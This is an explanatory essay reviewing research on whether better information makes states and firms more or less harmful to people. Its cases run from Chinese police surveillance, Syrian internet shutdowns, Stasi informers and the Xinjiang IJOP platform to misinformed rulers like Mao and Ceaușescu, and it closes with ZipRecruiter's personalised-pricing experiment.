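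Counties with cameras had 0.095 more detentions a year than those without, compared with an average of 0.13. This is a large proportional increase but a small number of people, about one extra detention per county every ten years, or roughly 60 a year across the whole pilot. The true number may be higher, because the database includes only detentions that human rights groups heard about. The effect remains after excluding Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest. But by 2017, the two groups of counties had the same number of detentions again. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest or that people may have learned to hide, but the data don't show which explanation is right.

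The evidence that the databases reduced benefits is more mixed. Annual welfare spending in counties with the early databases was about 31 million yuan lower than the comparison predicts, or roughly 60 yuan per resident in an average county. Spending on agriculture was 10 million yuan lower, and spending on education did not clearly change. Welfare spending still grew in these counties, but more slowly than elsewhere. The estimates are in yuan, not percentages, so counties with large budgets affect them more.

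After the cameras arrived, counties had 2.4% fewer hospital beds than the comparison predicts, and produced 4.7% less grain and about 11% less of their oil crops. The numbers of welfare centres and schoolchildren showed no clear change. Crop output is an odd measure of a government's generosity, but Xu uses it because counties help to fund farming. Xu also argues that city cameras could hardly have made rural services cheaper to run. But harvests would also shrink if pilot counties were building on farmland faster than other counties. The yearbooks behind these figures also leave out city districts, which make up more than a third of the places in the study.

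Counties might also have cut welfare because they had spent the money on police. Xu rejects this because the shortfall in welfare, education and agriculture is about 60% larger than the extra security spending, but the estimates are so imprecise that the two amounts could well be equal. Residents lose the same benefits under either explanation, but only Xu's implies that their rulers no longer needed to spend money to keep them compliant.

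In Xu's study, police surveillance probably increased political detentions for several years, and it may have slowed the growth of some benefits. These findings are narrower than Xu's conclusion that "improvements in governments' information make citizens worse off in dictatorships". Xu didn't measure how citizens fared overall, and cameras that help to catch dissidents may also help to catch burglars. Xu also can't separate the effect of the police knowing more from the effect of their being able to do more, since an officer with an identity scanner can act faster on things he already knew.

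The most important limit is that Xu applies the theory only to stable dictatorships that don't depend on oil or similar income, since Xu argues that such states rarely use mass repression. This excludes the frightened ruler who would have locked up 400 dockers. Xu's conclusion therefore concerns rulers who would otherwise have paid people to stay quiet.

### Fewer protests and fewer police

If surveillance works as Xu describes, protests should become rarer where the police have more of it. This is hard to check because police also buy surveillance in response to protests, so cities with more surveillance may also have more protests, even if surveillance prevents some of them.

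In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues matched 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with local purchases of facial-recognition AI. They first asked whether unrest leads to purchases. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much something varies), police purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had been only slightly higher just before the unrest.

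Something else, such as an economic boom, might still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To address this, Beraja and colleagues used local weather. When people are protesting in several parts of China, a thunderstorm in one city can affect whether people protest there, so some of the difference in unrest between cities is due to chance. Police still bought more AI after unrest that the researchers could attribute to the weather.

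Beraja and colleagues then used the weather to test whether the AI works. They found that one standard deviation more police AI reduced the effect of good protest weather on the number of incidents by about a quarter. For example, if such weather raised the number from two to six in a city whose police had little AI, it would raise it from two to five in a similar city with one standard deviation more. The reduction was at least half where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, but cameras without AI made no clear difference.

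Police choose how much AI to buy, whereas the weather is outside their control, so cities that bought a lot might have been calmer for other reasons. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest, so general enthusiasm for technology probably doesn't explain the result. Past unrest and local leaders' chances of promotion didn't explain it either, and allowing for police hiring hardly changed it. But the main estimate is only borderline significant in its simplest version. A police force that buys AI might also reduce unrest by recruiting informers or changing its tactics.

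Beraja and colleagues measured unrest, which is what a ruler cares about, but not how many people he hurt to reduce it, so the fall in protests could have come with more harm or less. The police might have arrested or frightened people, or officials might have dealt with complaints sooner. The incidents include demands for material aid, so some of the decline could be villages that stopped asking for help. The police may also have beaten fewer protesters, as Dragu and Lupu's argument about preventive repression suggests.

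They also found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying AI and put a larger share of the new officers in desk jobs, which leaves fewer officers on patrol who could refuse an order.

The effects can spread to other countries. When companies won a police contract after local unrest, they had produced almost 50% more software two years later, and they became about three times as likely to start exporting. A government that awards these contracts because it fears protest can therefore fund tools that other governments buy.

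### Rulers who are violent when they know less

Evidence about more violent rulers comes from the Syrian civil war. The Syrian government could cut off internet access region by region. Gohdes (2020), in *Repression Technology*, argues that deciding whether to do so was difficult because leaving the internet on helped the opposition organise but also let the government monitor messages and work out whom to attack. The Hertie School's *The connection between internet accessibility and state violence* notes that the government had a history of spying on people through telecommunications and extended this to social media.

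Gohdes compared targeted and untargeted killings across places and times with different levels of internet access. A larger share of the government's killings were targeted where people had more access than where the government restricted it. In an early version of the analysis, Gohdes (2014) estimated that about one in four killings in areas with full access was targeted.

A higher share of targeted killings could mean that the government is killing fewer people overall or more. Suppose that without internet access it kills 100 people in a district, 10 of them targeted. If access raises the targeted share to 25%, the government might now be killing 10 targeted people and 30 others, which is 60 fewer deaths. It might also be killing 30 targeted people and the same 90 others, which is 20 more deaths. Gohdes also found that shutdowns coincided with much more state violence overall, which fits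 the first possibility better.

The main doubt about this evidence is that the government chose when to shut down the internet. An army that is about to shell a district may cut off the district's internet first. In that case, the shutdown and the indiscriminate killing would be parts of one plan, and leaving the internet on would not have saved anyone. Violence during shutdowns was particularly high where the opposition was challenging government forces, which is where the army had most reason to attack.

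Xu cites Martin Dimitrov and Joseph Sassoon's comparison of communist Bulgaria and Iraq, which supports the same conclusion as the Syrian evidence. Bulgaria moved from mass repression to surveillance and targeted repression because its security service could gather detailed information about citizens. A comparison of two countries that differed in many other ways can't settle the question.

The Syrian and Chinese findings can both be right. Without good information, Chinese counties seem to have relied more on welfare, while the Syrian government killed more indiscriminately. Without his files, the dockers' ruler might likewise have raised wages or made mass arrests. These studies give some reason to believe that both kinds of ruler exist, but not that they are equally common.

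### Harm that arrest records miss

Counting arrests and deaths can make a well-informed state look gentler than it is. The Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, preferred quiet surveillance to open persecution. In the 1980s it had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 unofficial informers, who reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. It used their reports to damage reputations and careers. Students it suspected could lose the chance to go to university, and workers could lose promotions or jobs.

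In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) estimated how Stasi surveillance affected people after the regime had gone. East Germany made its laws centrally, but each Stasi district office decided how to watch its own territory, so the number of informers could differ across a district border even though the law was the same. They compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of these borders and isolated the part of each difference that reflected the district's general practice, which they measured from its other counties. They used surveys to follow people who had lived in these counties, including those who later moved, until 2010.

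In an average county, 0.38% of the population were active informers, with a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points. People from counties where the share was one standard deviation higher earned 84 euros a month less after reunification and spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed. They were also 4.5 percentage points less likely to say they would vote, and they trusted strangers slightly less. Lichter and colleagues found that lower educational attainment was a main reason for the economic losses.

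The main threat to this result is that districts with more informers may have differed in other ways. Lichter and colleagues found no clear differences in turnout, unemployment or self-employment in the 1920s and 1930s between counties that later had more informers and those that had fewer. The mix of industries didn't change abruptly at district borders either. But there were only 15 districts, so a few unusually zealous or incompetent district leaders could affect many of the comparisons.

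The study compares more spying with less in a country where the Stasi spied everywhere. It can't show that an East German government with no informers would have treated people better, since such a government might have imprisoned more people instead. AI surveillance also wouldn't do all of the same damage. People who learn that a friend has been reporting on them may stop trusting their friends, whereas a program that reads their messages gives them a reason to distrust the state. But a government can keep a student out of university just as easily with a program's report as with an informer's.

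Xu describes a case in Venezuela where the state gained little except a list of names. In 2004, Hugo Chávez's government identified several million voters who had tried to remove him from office, and it gave officials the list in an easily searched program. Xu cites research by Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues, which found that the listed voters' earnings then fell by 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. Across millions of people, that is a great deal of harm, and it would not appear in any count of political prisoners.

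### Catching officials who lie about the air

China's air pollution monitors provide the clearest case of accurate information helping citizens. The central government wanted cleaner air and judged local officials partly on air quality, but it let those officials report their own readings. They could leave out the worst hours or send in a lower number.

In late 2012, cities began connecting their monitors to a system that sent readings to the central government and the public in real time. *E vs G Environmental Policy and Earnings Manipulation in China* (2025) explains that continuous monitoring stopped local authorities from reporting only the cleaner days or times. The system could also compare readings from nearby monitors and flag discrepancies.

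In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020) used a *regression discontinuity* to test for a sudden jump in reported pollution on the exact date each city automated its reporting. There was no reason to expect the air to get much dirtier that day, so a jump would suggest that officials had been under-reporting.

After monitoring was automated at 654 stations in 123 cities, reported levels of PM10, a type of particle pollution, jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre to an average of 99.5. Satellite measurements showed no jump, and the equipment for measuring PM10 had not changed, so officials had been hiding roughly a third of the pollution. Some cities could have picked a convenient date to automate, but the jump was larger, at 57 micrograms, in those that waited for the official deadline.

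Greenstone and colleagues also examined 74 cities one by one and found clear under-reporting in 33. It was worse in poorer cities and those with dirtier air. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) concludes from the published version that manipulation was widespread. Earlier research implies that people in China who permanently breathe an extra 35 micrograms of pollution lose about 2.2 years of life on average.

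After automation, online searches for anti-haze masks tripled and searches for air filters rose by 17% to 20%. These searches closely track sales, so more people probably protected themselves. The government was publicising the dangers of pollution at the time, and Greenstone and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of that campaign from that of the new readings.

However, this benefit came from citizens, not the ruler, learning the truth. Greenstone and colleagues argue that reliable data also helped the central government reduce pollution. That is plausible, since satellites showed the air improving over the period and a government can't punish a city for pollution it doesn't know about. But their method detects false readings and doesn't test what the central government did once it had accurate ones.

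### Which information helps citizens

A ruler can use information about individuals to arrest dissidents, which he can't do with information about dust. But the cases also differ in who else could see the information and in what the state would probably have done without it, so they don't establish that information about officials and living conditions helps citizens while information about individuals hurts them.

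| Case | What the state learned | Who else could see it | Likely conduct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Shield, China | Who was politically active, and where they travelled | Nobody outside the state | More welfare and fewer political arrests |
| Facial recognition, China | Who took part in unrest | Nobody outside the state | Unclear |
| Internet monitoring, Syria | Who its opponents were and where to find them | Nobody outside the state | More indiscriminate killing |
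| Stasi informers, East Germany | Private opinions and friendships | Nobody outside the state | Unclear |
| Air monitors, China | How dirty the air was, and which cities had lied | The public | Continued reliance on false readings |

Syria is an exception to the simple rule if Gohdes is right that the government killed more indiscriminately when it knew less. In that case, information about individuals may have saved bystanders, even though it helped the government kill its opponents. Information about officials can also do harm, because a state that can catch an official falsifying pollution data could use similar methods to catch the police clerk who warns the dockers.

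The air monitors are also the only case in the table where the public received the information, so it is impossible to tell how much good the readings would have done if the government had kept them to itself. The government would have had less reason to act on them, and people would not have known to buy masks. Public pressure also helped bring about the system. In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing began publishing its own hourly pollution readings, which were usually higher than the official ones, and people started to doubt their government's figures. When subjects can check a ruler's claims, he has an additional selfish reason to want accurate data.

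Language models could make it easier both to check on officials and to read citizens' messages. China's experience suggests that a state may invest in both.

The effect of better information also depends on which part of the state gets it. The central government learned from the air monitors what city officials had been hiding. The Golden Shield helped local police stop petitioners on their way to Beijing, some of whom would have complained about local officials. The project may therefore have helped county leaders learn more about their residents but left the central government knowing less about its counties.

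## Case reports: misinformed rulers and AI surveillance systems

One decision by a misinformed ruler can do more harm than all the political arrests Xu counted in China. Such decisions are too rare to study statistically, so the evidence comes from histories of particular rulers. Historians can often establish what a ruler got wrong, but they have to guess, in part, what he would have done if he had known the truth. They can guess better if there is a record of how he responded to an unwelcome truth on another occasion.

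### Ceauşescu in December 1989

Nicolae Ceauşescu's decision to hold the rally at which a crowd jeered him was the last of several misjudgements he made in one week. The protests began in Timişoara, a city in western Romania, where police tried to evict an ethnic Hungarian pastor and local people came out to protect him. *New Evidence on the 1989 Crisis in Romania* (Munteanu, 2001) describes how Ceauşescu blamed foreign spies and ordered the police, the army and the Securitate (his secret police) to use all the force they needed. These forces killed more than 70 people in the first few days.

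Nicolae Ceaușescu apparently believed that foreign tourists were spies. On 17 December 1989 he told party leaders that the tourists had all become agents, and barred all visitors except those from North Korea, China and Cuba, according to *The Archive of the Romanian Revolution of December 1989*. Communist governments had just fallen across eastern Europe, but he seemed unconcerned about what this might mean for Romania when he met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that month, according to *The end of the Cold War in Romania, 1989*.

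On 18 December Ceauşescu left for a state visit to Iran, which the Center for History and New Media describes as a show of unconcern. By 20 December it was clear that only a massacre would end the protests in Timişoara. The army didn't want to carry one out while he was abroad, so it went back to barracks. He came home that day and ordered the rally. When it turned against him, his forces fired on crowds in Bucharest too. Munteanu cites an official count of 162 dead, and hundreds more died in confused fighting after Ceauşescu fled.

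The safest guess about the episode is that an adviser who understood the public mood would have told Ceauşescu to cancel the rally, and this advice would have helped him more than it helped Romanians. The same adviser would have told him not to go to Iran. If he had stayed home, the army might have carried out the massacre that it avoided in his absence.

Ceauşescu rationed food and heating through the 1980s so that Romania could repay its foreign debts. An early forecast could have shown him where this would lead and might have done more good than later advice, but he kept the rationing despite the warnings he did get. Workers in the city of Braşov stormed the local party headquarters in 1987, and six veteran communists published a letter against his policies in March 1989. The regime imprisoned or banished many of the workers and put the six under house arrest.

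Judging by that record, accurate information would probably have improved Ceaușescu's tactics without changing his policies. The killings in Timişoara seem to have resulted mostly from his interests rather than from misinformation. He was willing to shoot civilians when he thought he faced a foreign plot, and he would have had more to fear if he had known that the whole city opposed him.

### Grain reports in China's Great Leap Forward

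China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed between 16.5 million and 45 million people. It followed the Great Leap Forward, a campaign in which Mao Zedong's government merged farms into huge communes and set impossible harvest targets. Local officials competed to report that they had met the targets. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, when the true figure was around 200 million. It collected grain based on reports like these.

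The economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared studied the famine in a 2015 article and found that, on average, rural people kept enough food to prevent a severe famine. They also found that death rates were higher in regions that grew more food per person, the reverse of the usual pattern. They argue this happened because the state set each region's quota from the harvest it expected, took a larger share from productive regions, and couldn't adjust when harvests fell short.

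Two counties of equal population can show how this works. One expects to grow 300 kilos of grain per person and the other 200. The state plans to leave each person 170, so it sets quotas of 130 and 30. Then both harvests fall by a fifth. The richer county grows 240 kilos per person, hands over 130 and keeps 110. The poorer one grows 160, hands over 30 and keeps 130. If a person needs 115 kilos to survive, people starve only in the richer county. A government that knew the real harvests could have taken the same total and left everyone with 120.

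Deaths of this kind are harm by mistake, since the state gained no grain from them and lost the farmers.

In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, Putkaradze (2024) suggests why false reports persist. An official who has reported 300 tonnes instead of 200 can't easily start reporting honestly, because the true figure would look like a sudden collapse. In Putkaradze's mathematical model, the ruler responds only to the part of a problem he can see. If the harvest is 100 tonnes below plan and officials hide 60, he acts as if it were 40 below. He governs effectively for up to about a year, and then conditions get worse for many years while he thinks he is doing reasonably well. Putkaradze matches the model to Soviet grain production from 1928 to 1940, but harvest data from one country isn't enough to separate the damage caused by lies from the damage caused by the policies themselves.

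Mao heard the truth from some people. In July 1959 his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote him a private letter about the failures of the Great Leap Forward. Mao purged Peng and began a campaign against "rightists", which made honest reporting more dangerous. Mao also believed that peasants were hiding grain, so he could take reports of hunger as evidence of theft. The leadership retreated only in late 1960, after news of mass deaths in Xinyang, a prefecture in central China, reached Beijing. It then began importing grain and let families farm private plots again.

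Mao's retreat suggests that he didn't want tens of millions of people to die, and that earlier proof might have saved many of them. But he also wanted grain for the cities and for export. China exported about 4 million tonnes in 1959, and he would probably have taken much of that even with perfect figures. Some peasants really were hiding grain, and a better-informed state could have found it. Far fewer people would very likely have died under a well-informed Mao, though nobody can say with confidence how many.

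### What Putin knew before invading Ukraine

Egorov and Sonin's theory that repressive rulers choose loyal advisers over competent ones fits Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but the documentary evidence is limited. In March 2022 American officials released an intelligence assessment that Putin's advisers were misleading him about the army's failures and the effect of sanctions because they were afraid of him. That assessment came from a hostile government and concerned the weeks after the invasion began.

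The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that, before Russia invaded Ukraine that February, officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, had assured the Kremlin that Ukraine's government would fall quickly. Polls for the same service had found that most Ukrainians would regard Russian troops as occupiers. Outsiders don't know whether Putin saw those polls.

Three days before the invasion of Ukraine, Putin berated the head of his foreign intelligence service on television for stumbling over an answer. In November 2021, CIA director William Burns had gone to Moscow to warn the Russian leadership that an invasion would have severe consequences. But by Fearon's reasoning, Putin had some reason to discount the warning, because a rival would have issued it whether or not it was true.

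Accurate advice might have led Putin to call off the invasion of Ukraine, or to send a larger and better-supplied army and concentrate it in the east. His later conduct favours the second possibility. By April 2022 he could no longer have believed that Ukrainians wouldn't fight, but he kept his aims. He pulled his troops back from Kyiv, moved the effort to the east, and in September called up 300,000 reservists. This evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because abandoning the war would have made him look defeated, whereas before the invasion he could have backed out and denied that he had planned to attack.

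Accurate advice could have reduced the expected harm even if it had left a real chance of a worse war. In an example with invented numbers, the actual invasion did 100 units of harm and a better-planned one would have done 150. If an informed Putin had been 50% likely to invade, the expected harm would have been 75. The advice would have increased the expected harm only if the probability of invasion had stayed above two-thirds. A better-planned invasion might, however, have killed fewer people while leaving all of Ukraine under occupation.

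### The platform in Xinjiang

A ruler can reduce his dependence on frightened informants by recording what people do. The authorities in Xinjiang, a region of north-west China with 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, use a policing system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes how the system works, based on an analysis of the app that officials carry. A security company reverse-engineered the app but had no access to the central system.

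The data come from street cameras, checkpoints, and devices that record the identity of nearby phones and computers. The platform tracks the location of phones, identity cards and vehicles, as well as parcels, electricity use and visits to petrol stations. Officials also visit homes and add details such as a person's height and the colour of his car.

Much of the processing seems to consist of simple rules. For example, if the person driving a car isn't its registered owner, the platform alerts an official to investigate. Other triggers include using too much electricity, avoiding the front door, and using any of 51 internet tools, such as WhatsApp. The official visits the person and files a report. Officials then decide, without a court, whether to send the person to a "political education" camp. Up to a million people are in these camps, according to estimates that Human Rights Watch considers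 credible. Others face house arrest or a ban on leaving their home area.

Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analyses a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in Xinjiang. The platform flagged one woman, Ms T, for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number. Human Rights Watch rang the number and reached her sister.

China's government says it is fighting terrorism and claims that its technology picks out criminals "with precision". Violent attacks had taken place, including the 2014 bombing of a market in the regional capital. About a tenth of the people on the Aksu List were there for terrorism or extremism. None of them was listed as having committed or planned violence, and about four in five of them were there because they were related to a suspect.

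The information about Ms T was correct, and so, presumably, was the entry for a man whom officials detained for having studied the Quran in the mid-1980s. If the state wanted only to catch terrorists, these detentions would be false alarms, and a better system would spare most of the detainees. But a state that wants to change a whole people's religion and loyalties would count detaining a devout man as a success, and a more accurate system would help it find more people like him. The official name for the camps supports this second interpretation.

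An official who worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch that local quotas led officers to arrest people at random, including drunkards and people who argued in the street, and accuse them of extremism. More accurate data might have spared the drunkards, but officers with a quota to fill would have taken others in their place. The official also said that officers later became so tired of the alerts that they asked leading questions and recorded that everything was fine. This may have kept some people out of detention, and AI that did the checking itself would remove that protection.

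The random arrests suggest that the authorities might have detained as many people with paper files. The platform more clearly makes repression less harmful to the economy. Under Mao, the state confined people to the place where they were registered, which kept workers from moving to where they were needed. According to Human Rights Watch, the new system restores much of that control but restricts some people more than others, so most workers can still move. A ruler who needs his subjects' labour, like Olson's settled bandit, has less reason for restraint once he can confine only the people he distrusts.

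### Predicting who will become a dissident

The IJOP mostly checks people's past behavior against a list of rules, but Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells a commercial version of China's internet censorship system, has tried to predict what people will do next. Many of its internal documents appeared online in September 2025. Benson and Goldstein (2026), in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, found that the company's researchers wanted language models to combine people's location histories, browsing and social ties, and to link their movements to their online activity in real time.

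The system would produce a profile of each person it classified as "harmful", including what that person might do and with whom. Chinese officials often use "harmful" as a euphemism for political dissent, as Business Standard noted in June 2026. A government could use the profile to question or detain someone before any protest, the kind of preventive repression that Dragu and Lupu modelled. Geedge did the work with Mesa Lab, a government-supported research arm, and it appears to be at the research stage. Geedge has exported monitoring systems to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan, but nobody has shown that any government uses the predictive version.

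A shortage of chips seems to have slowed the research. The United States banned exports of the best AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia sold China slower versions, such as the A800, until the US government banned those a year later. The phrase "GPU limitations" appears in Geedge's records from 2024 (GPUs are the chips that run most AI). Its researchers then turned towards knowledge graphs, which store facts about people and their connections so that a program can look them up without running a large model. They also looked for ways to get more out of the A800s they had.

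American officials told Business Standard that Geedge has enough chips for its current products. They think the most ambitious version would need more advanced chips than China can get, especially if it included phone calls or video. The officials have an interest in showing that the controls work, and Benson and Goldstein argue for stricter ones. The timing supports their account but doesn't prove it. The documents also end in 2024, and language models have since become much cheaper to run. Chinese police bureaus have been rushing to use DeepSeek's models for other kinds of prediction.

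A state short of chips can still watch the people it already suspects, so a shortage protects them less than it protects others. If updating one profile takes a chip one minute a day, profiling a city of 5 million people would keep about 3,500 chips busy around the clock, but profiling the 5,000 dockers would take only four. The state may also rely on cruder methods, such as suspecting anyone connected to a suspect, which is how many people came to be on the Aksu List. Benson and Goldstein argue that even inaccurate predictions can extend repression to harmless people.

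### Cameras in Russia and Iran

In February 2026 a 15-year-old girl in southern Russia wrote "Navalny", the name of the late opposition leader, on a bus stop, and a court gave her 70 hours of compulsory labour. A pensioner who wrote "No to War" on buildings received three years of restricted freedom. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* reports that the authorities identified both from surveillance footage, but not whether software recognised their faces.

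Moscow's use of facial recognition is better documented. By 2023 the city had more than 220,000 video devices connected to a single data centre. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) describes Sfera, a system in the Moscow metro that the authorities presented as a convenient way to pay fares. Its cameras capture passengers' faces, and it can draw on records from public services and passport databases. By 2022 police had used its matches to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Many people who had protested before reported that police arrested them ahead of major holidays, when no protest was planned.

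Nikolay Glukhin, whom the metro's cameras identified after he demonstrated alone in 2019, took Russia to the European Court of Human Rights. He won in 2023, as Anastasopoulos and Lian recount, but by then Russia had stopped recognising the court.

These systems do harm when they work. Most police forces won't try to find out who wrote two words on a wall if it takes a detective a week, but they may if it takes ten minutes. Better identification therefore makes it worthwhile to punish smaller acts. This is harm by interest, and most of it probably would not have happened without the cameras.

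Cameras may also have replaced some rougher policing. On 21 April 2021, during protests in support of Navalny, Moscow police detained only about 30 people in the streets while police in St Petersburg detained around 800, according to the monitoring group OVD-Info. In the following days, Moscow police went to protesters' homes with images from the cameras. Protesters in Moscow were therefore less likely to be beaten in the street, but they faced a greater risk of police coming to their homes later. Comparing two cities on one day can't show which effect was larger.

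Iran's government installed AI cameras after the 2022 protests to catch women who didn't cover their hair. Software matches a woman's face or her car's number plate to state records, and the police can send her a warning or impound the car. Global Voices reports that Iran has bought facial recognition from Chinese companies and a Russian one.

Many women defied the cameras, and in January 2026 millions of people across all 31 provinces joined the largest protests since the 1979 revolution. The state suppressed the protests with live ammunition and foreign militias. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

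The uprising is weak evidence for their claim that AI can't stop determined resistance, because the cameras were designed to enforce a dress code, not to find the organisers of a revolt. But it does show that knowing who people are is of limited use. A police force that can arrest 1,000 people a day would need almost three years to arrest a million, even with a perfect list of names. The regime relied on killing once protest had spread that far.

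The regime may have underestimated public anger beforehand. A good forecast might have led it to make concessions or to arrest more people in December, though either is a guess. The killing itself doesn't look like a mistake about facts, because the threat was real and the regime survived.

### Choosing targets for deportation in the United States

Democratic governments use similar tools. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, mentions scrutiny of software for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that arrests people for deportation. In 2025 ICE hired the software company Palantir to build ImmigrationOS for about $30 million. According to contract documents, the system is meant to help officers choose whom to arrest and to track who has left the country. ICE has published little about how it ranks people.

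The government defends the software by saying it directs officers to violent criminals, gang members and people who have overstayed their visas. In November 2025 nearly three-quarters of the people in ICE detention had no criminal conviction, according to TRAC, a research group that collects government records. That figure covers everyone in detention, however the agency found them, so it doesn't show whether the software works as the government says.

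The effect of better information here depends on what limits the number of arrests. White House officials spoke in 2025 of a goal of 3,000 arrests a day. If officers must reach that number and can find only 500 people with serious convictions, they will arrest 2,500 others. If software helped them find 1,000 people with serious convictions, they would arrest 2,000 others. But if officers stop only when they run out of addresses, better addresses will lead to more arrests of every kind.

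Researchers know more about the cameras of Flock Safety, a private company whose network photographs number plates in more than 6,000 American cities. Businesses, residents' associations and police forces operate the cameras. The network compares plates with official records, including an FBI database, and police can search it to see where a car has been. Flock and its police customers defend the network as a way to solve crimes.

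Sania and colleagues found that informal sharing arrangements let federal agencies get around state laws on the use of this data. Officers must record a reason for each search, but they often write one too vague for an auditor to tell what the search was for. Some of the federal databases are also out of date, so police may stop drivers who have done nothing wrong.

### Six systems compared

Sania and colleagues compared six surveillance systems, including Flock, Sfera and the IJOP. They traced each one from the original idea to its current use, using public sources such as leaks, audits and procurement notices. They found many of the same features in democracies and autocracies, including merged databases, gaps in the law and human checks that did little, although they had expected clear differences between the two.

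| System | What it picks out | Check on errors or misuse | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| IJOP, Xinjiang | Residents who break its rules of normal behaviour | Officials investigate each alert | Officials faced arrest quotas and later skimped on checks |
| Sfera, Moscow | Faces in the metro | A 2022 law on biometric data | The law exempts police and security services |
| Lavender, Gaza | Suspected militants for the Israeli army to target | Analysts review each target | Analysts reportedly spent about 20 seconds confirming that a target was male |
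| Flock, United States | Number plates | Officers record a reason for each search | Many recorded reasons are too vague to audit |
| Facial recognition vans, Britain | Faces of wanted people | Police procedures | Procedures vary, and police have wide discretion |
| SlimmeCheck, Amsterdam | Welfare applications that may be fraudulent | A pilot and bias audits | The city scrapped the system |

The Israeli army says that its analysts verify every target against international law and its own rules. Lavender reportedly misidentified about one person in ten. An analyst who spends 20 seconds on each target can approve 180 an hour. At that error rate, about 18 of them would be wrong, and the analyst would be unlikely to notice which.

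In Amsterdam, by contrast, officials ended the SlimmeCheck project, citing tests in which the system wrongly flagged applicants from outside the Netherlands more often than Dutch ones and performed worse than the city's existing process. Accurate information about their own AI led them to do less harm, though the results were public, so their critics could read them too.

Sania and colleagues also conclude that these systems don't need advanced or very accurate AI to do harm, so the cases are limited evidence about the effects of epistemic uplift. A platform that sends police to the home of anyone who uses too much electricity increases the state's power over its subjects, even though the state may learn very little about them from it.

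### The choice of cases

The comparison covers six systems that were already controversial, and the researchers looked for features that enable repression, leaving those that restrain it for later work. They were therefore likely to find harmful features in all six, so the result can't show how common such features are among government AI systems. It does show that a democratic constitution is not enough to prevent them.

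The cases of the three misinformed rulers have a similar problem. Every ruler is wrong about something, so a historian who starts from a disaster will nearly always find a false report behind it. If half of all rulers were badly misinformed and half of all disasters happened under them, misinformation would make no difference to the risk, but historians could still find many examples of disasters under misinformed rulers.

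Histories rarely record rulers who learned the truth in time, whatever they did with it. Information about surveillance systems comes mostly from leaks, rights groups and companies with products to sell, and it covers abuses and ambitions more than systems that sit unused. It also can't show what the same police would have done without the software.

A different choice of cases could reverse the conclusion. The Stasi gave East Germany's leaders detailed reports on their citizens, and in the autumn of 1989 those leaders lost power without shooting the crowds. Comparing East Germany with Romania, where security forces shot protesters a few weeks later, suggests that well-informed regimes are milder. Using Xinjiang instead of East Germany suggests the opposite. To find out which is typical, researchers would have to select rulers by how much they knew before looking at what they did.

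## Field evidence on firms that know more about markets and customers

Firms are easier to study than rulers because a company can charge randomly chosen customers different prices and see how they respond, while historians can only guess what Mao would have done with honest harvest figures. A firm's motives are clearer than a ruler's, since firms exist largely to make money for their owners. Researchers can also estimate in money what a firm gains by knowing more, and what its customers gain or lose.

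### Prices fitted to each buyer

Suppose a good costs nothing to supply and is worth 10 to one person, 6 to a second and 3 to a third. A seller who knows these values but can't tell the buyers apart has to set a single price. Charging 10 would bring in 10, charging 6 would bring in 12 (two people would buy), and charging 3 would bring in 9, so he charges 6. The first buyer pays 4 less than the good is worth to her, a gain that economists call *consumer surplus*. The second breaks even, and the third doesn't buy.

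If the seller can tell the buyers apart, he can use *personalised pricing* and charge them 10, 6 and 3. All three now get the good, which is an improvement, but the seller takes the full 19 it is worth to them. The table also includes a seller who knows less than either of these, and one who can identify only the third buyer, perhaps because she has a student card.

| What the seller knows | Prices | Buyers served | Seller gets | Buyers keep |
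|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very little, so he charges a low price to be safe | 3 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| The three values, but not who holds which | 6 | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| The three values, and who the third buyer is | 6, 6 and 3 | 3 | 15 | 4 |
| Everything | 10, 6 and 3 | 3 | 19 | 0 |

The seller gains at every step, as we would expect from Blackwell's theorem. The buyers lose at the first and last steps, but not when the seller learns to recognise the student.

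*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022) reports a 2015 pricing experiment on real customers of ZipRecruiter, a website that matches employers with job seekers. Over about a month, 7,867 small businesses that reached the payment page were each shown one of ten monthly prices, chosen at random, from $19 to $399. Raising the price from the usual $99 to $199 reduced sign-ups by only about a quarter.

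Dubé and Misra used these results to estimate how much each kind of business would pay, based on answers it gave when registering, such as its state, the type of job and the benefits it offered. An extra customer cost ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so they treated revenue as profit. They estimated that the best single price, $327, would raise profit by 55%, although the share of businesses signing up would fall from 25% to 12%. Personalised prices would raise profit by a further 19%. These prices ranged from $126 to $6,292, with a median of $277.

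63% of the businesses would pay less under personalised pricing than under a single price of $327. Total consumer surplus would still fall by 25%, because the minority who paid more would lose more than the majority gained. For each business that reached the payment page, ZipRecruiter would gain about $8 and customers would lose about $24. This is worse than in the example with three buyers, where the seller knew exactly what each buyer would pay and gained more than the buyers lost. ZipRecruiter had to guess from a registration form, and it would probably have driven away some businesses by quoting them too high a price.

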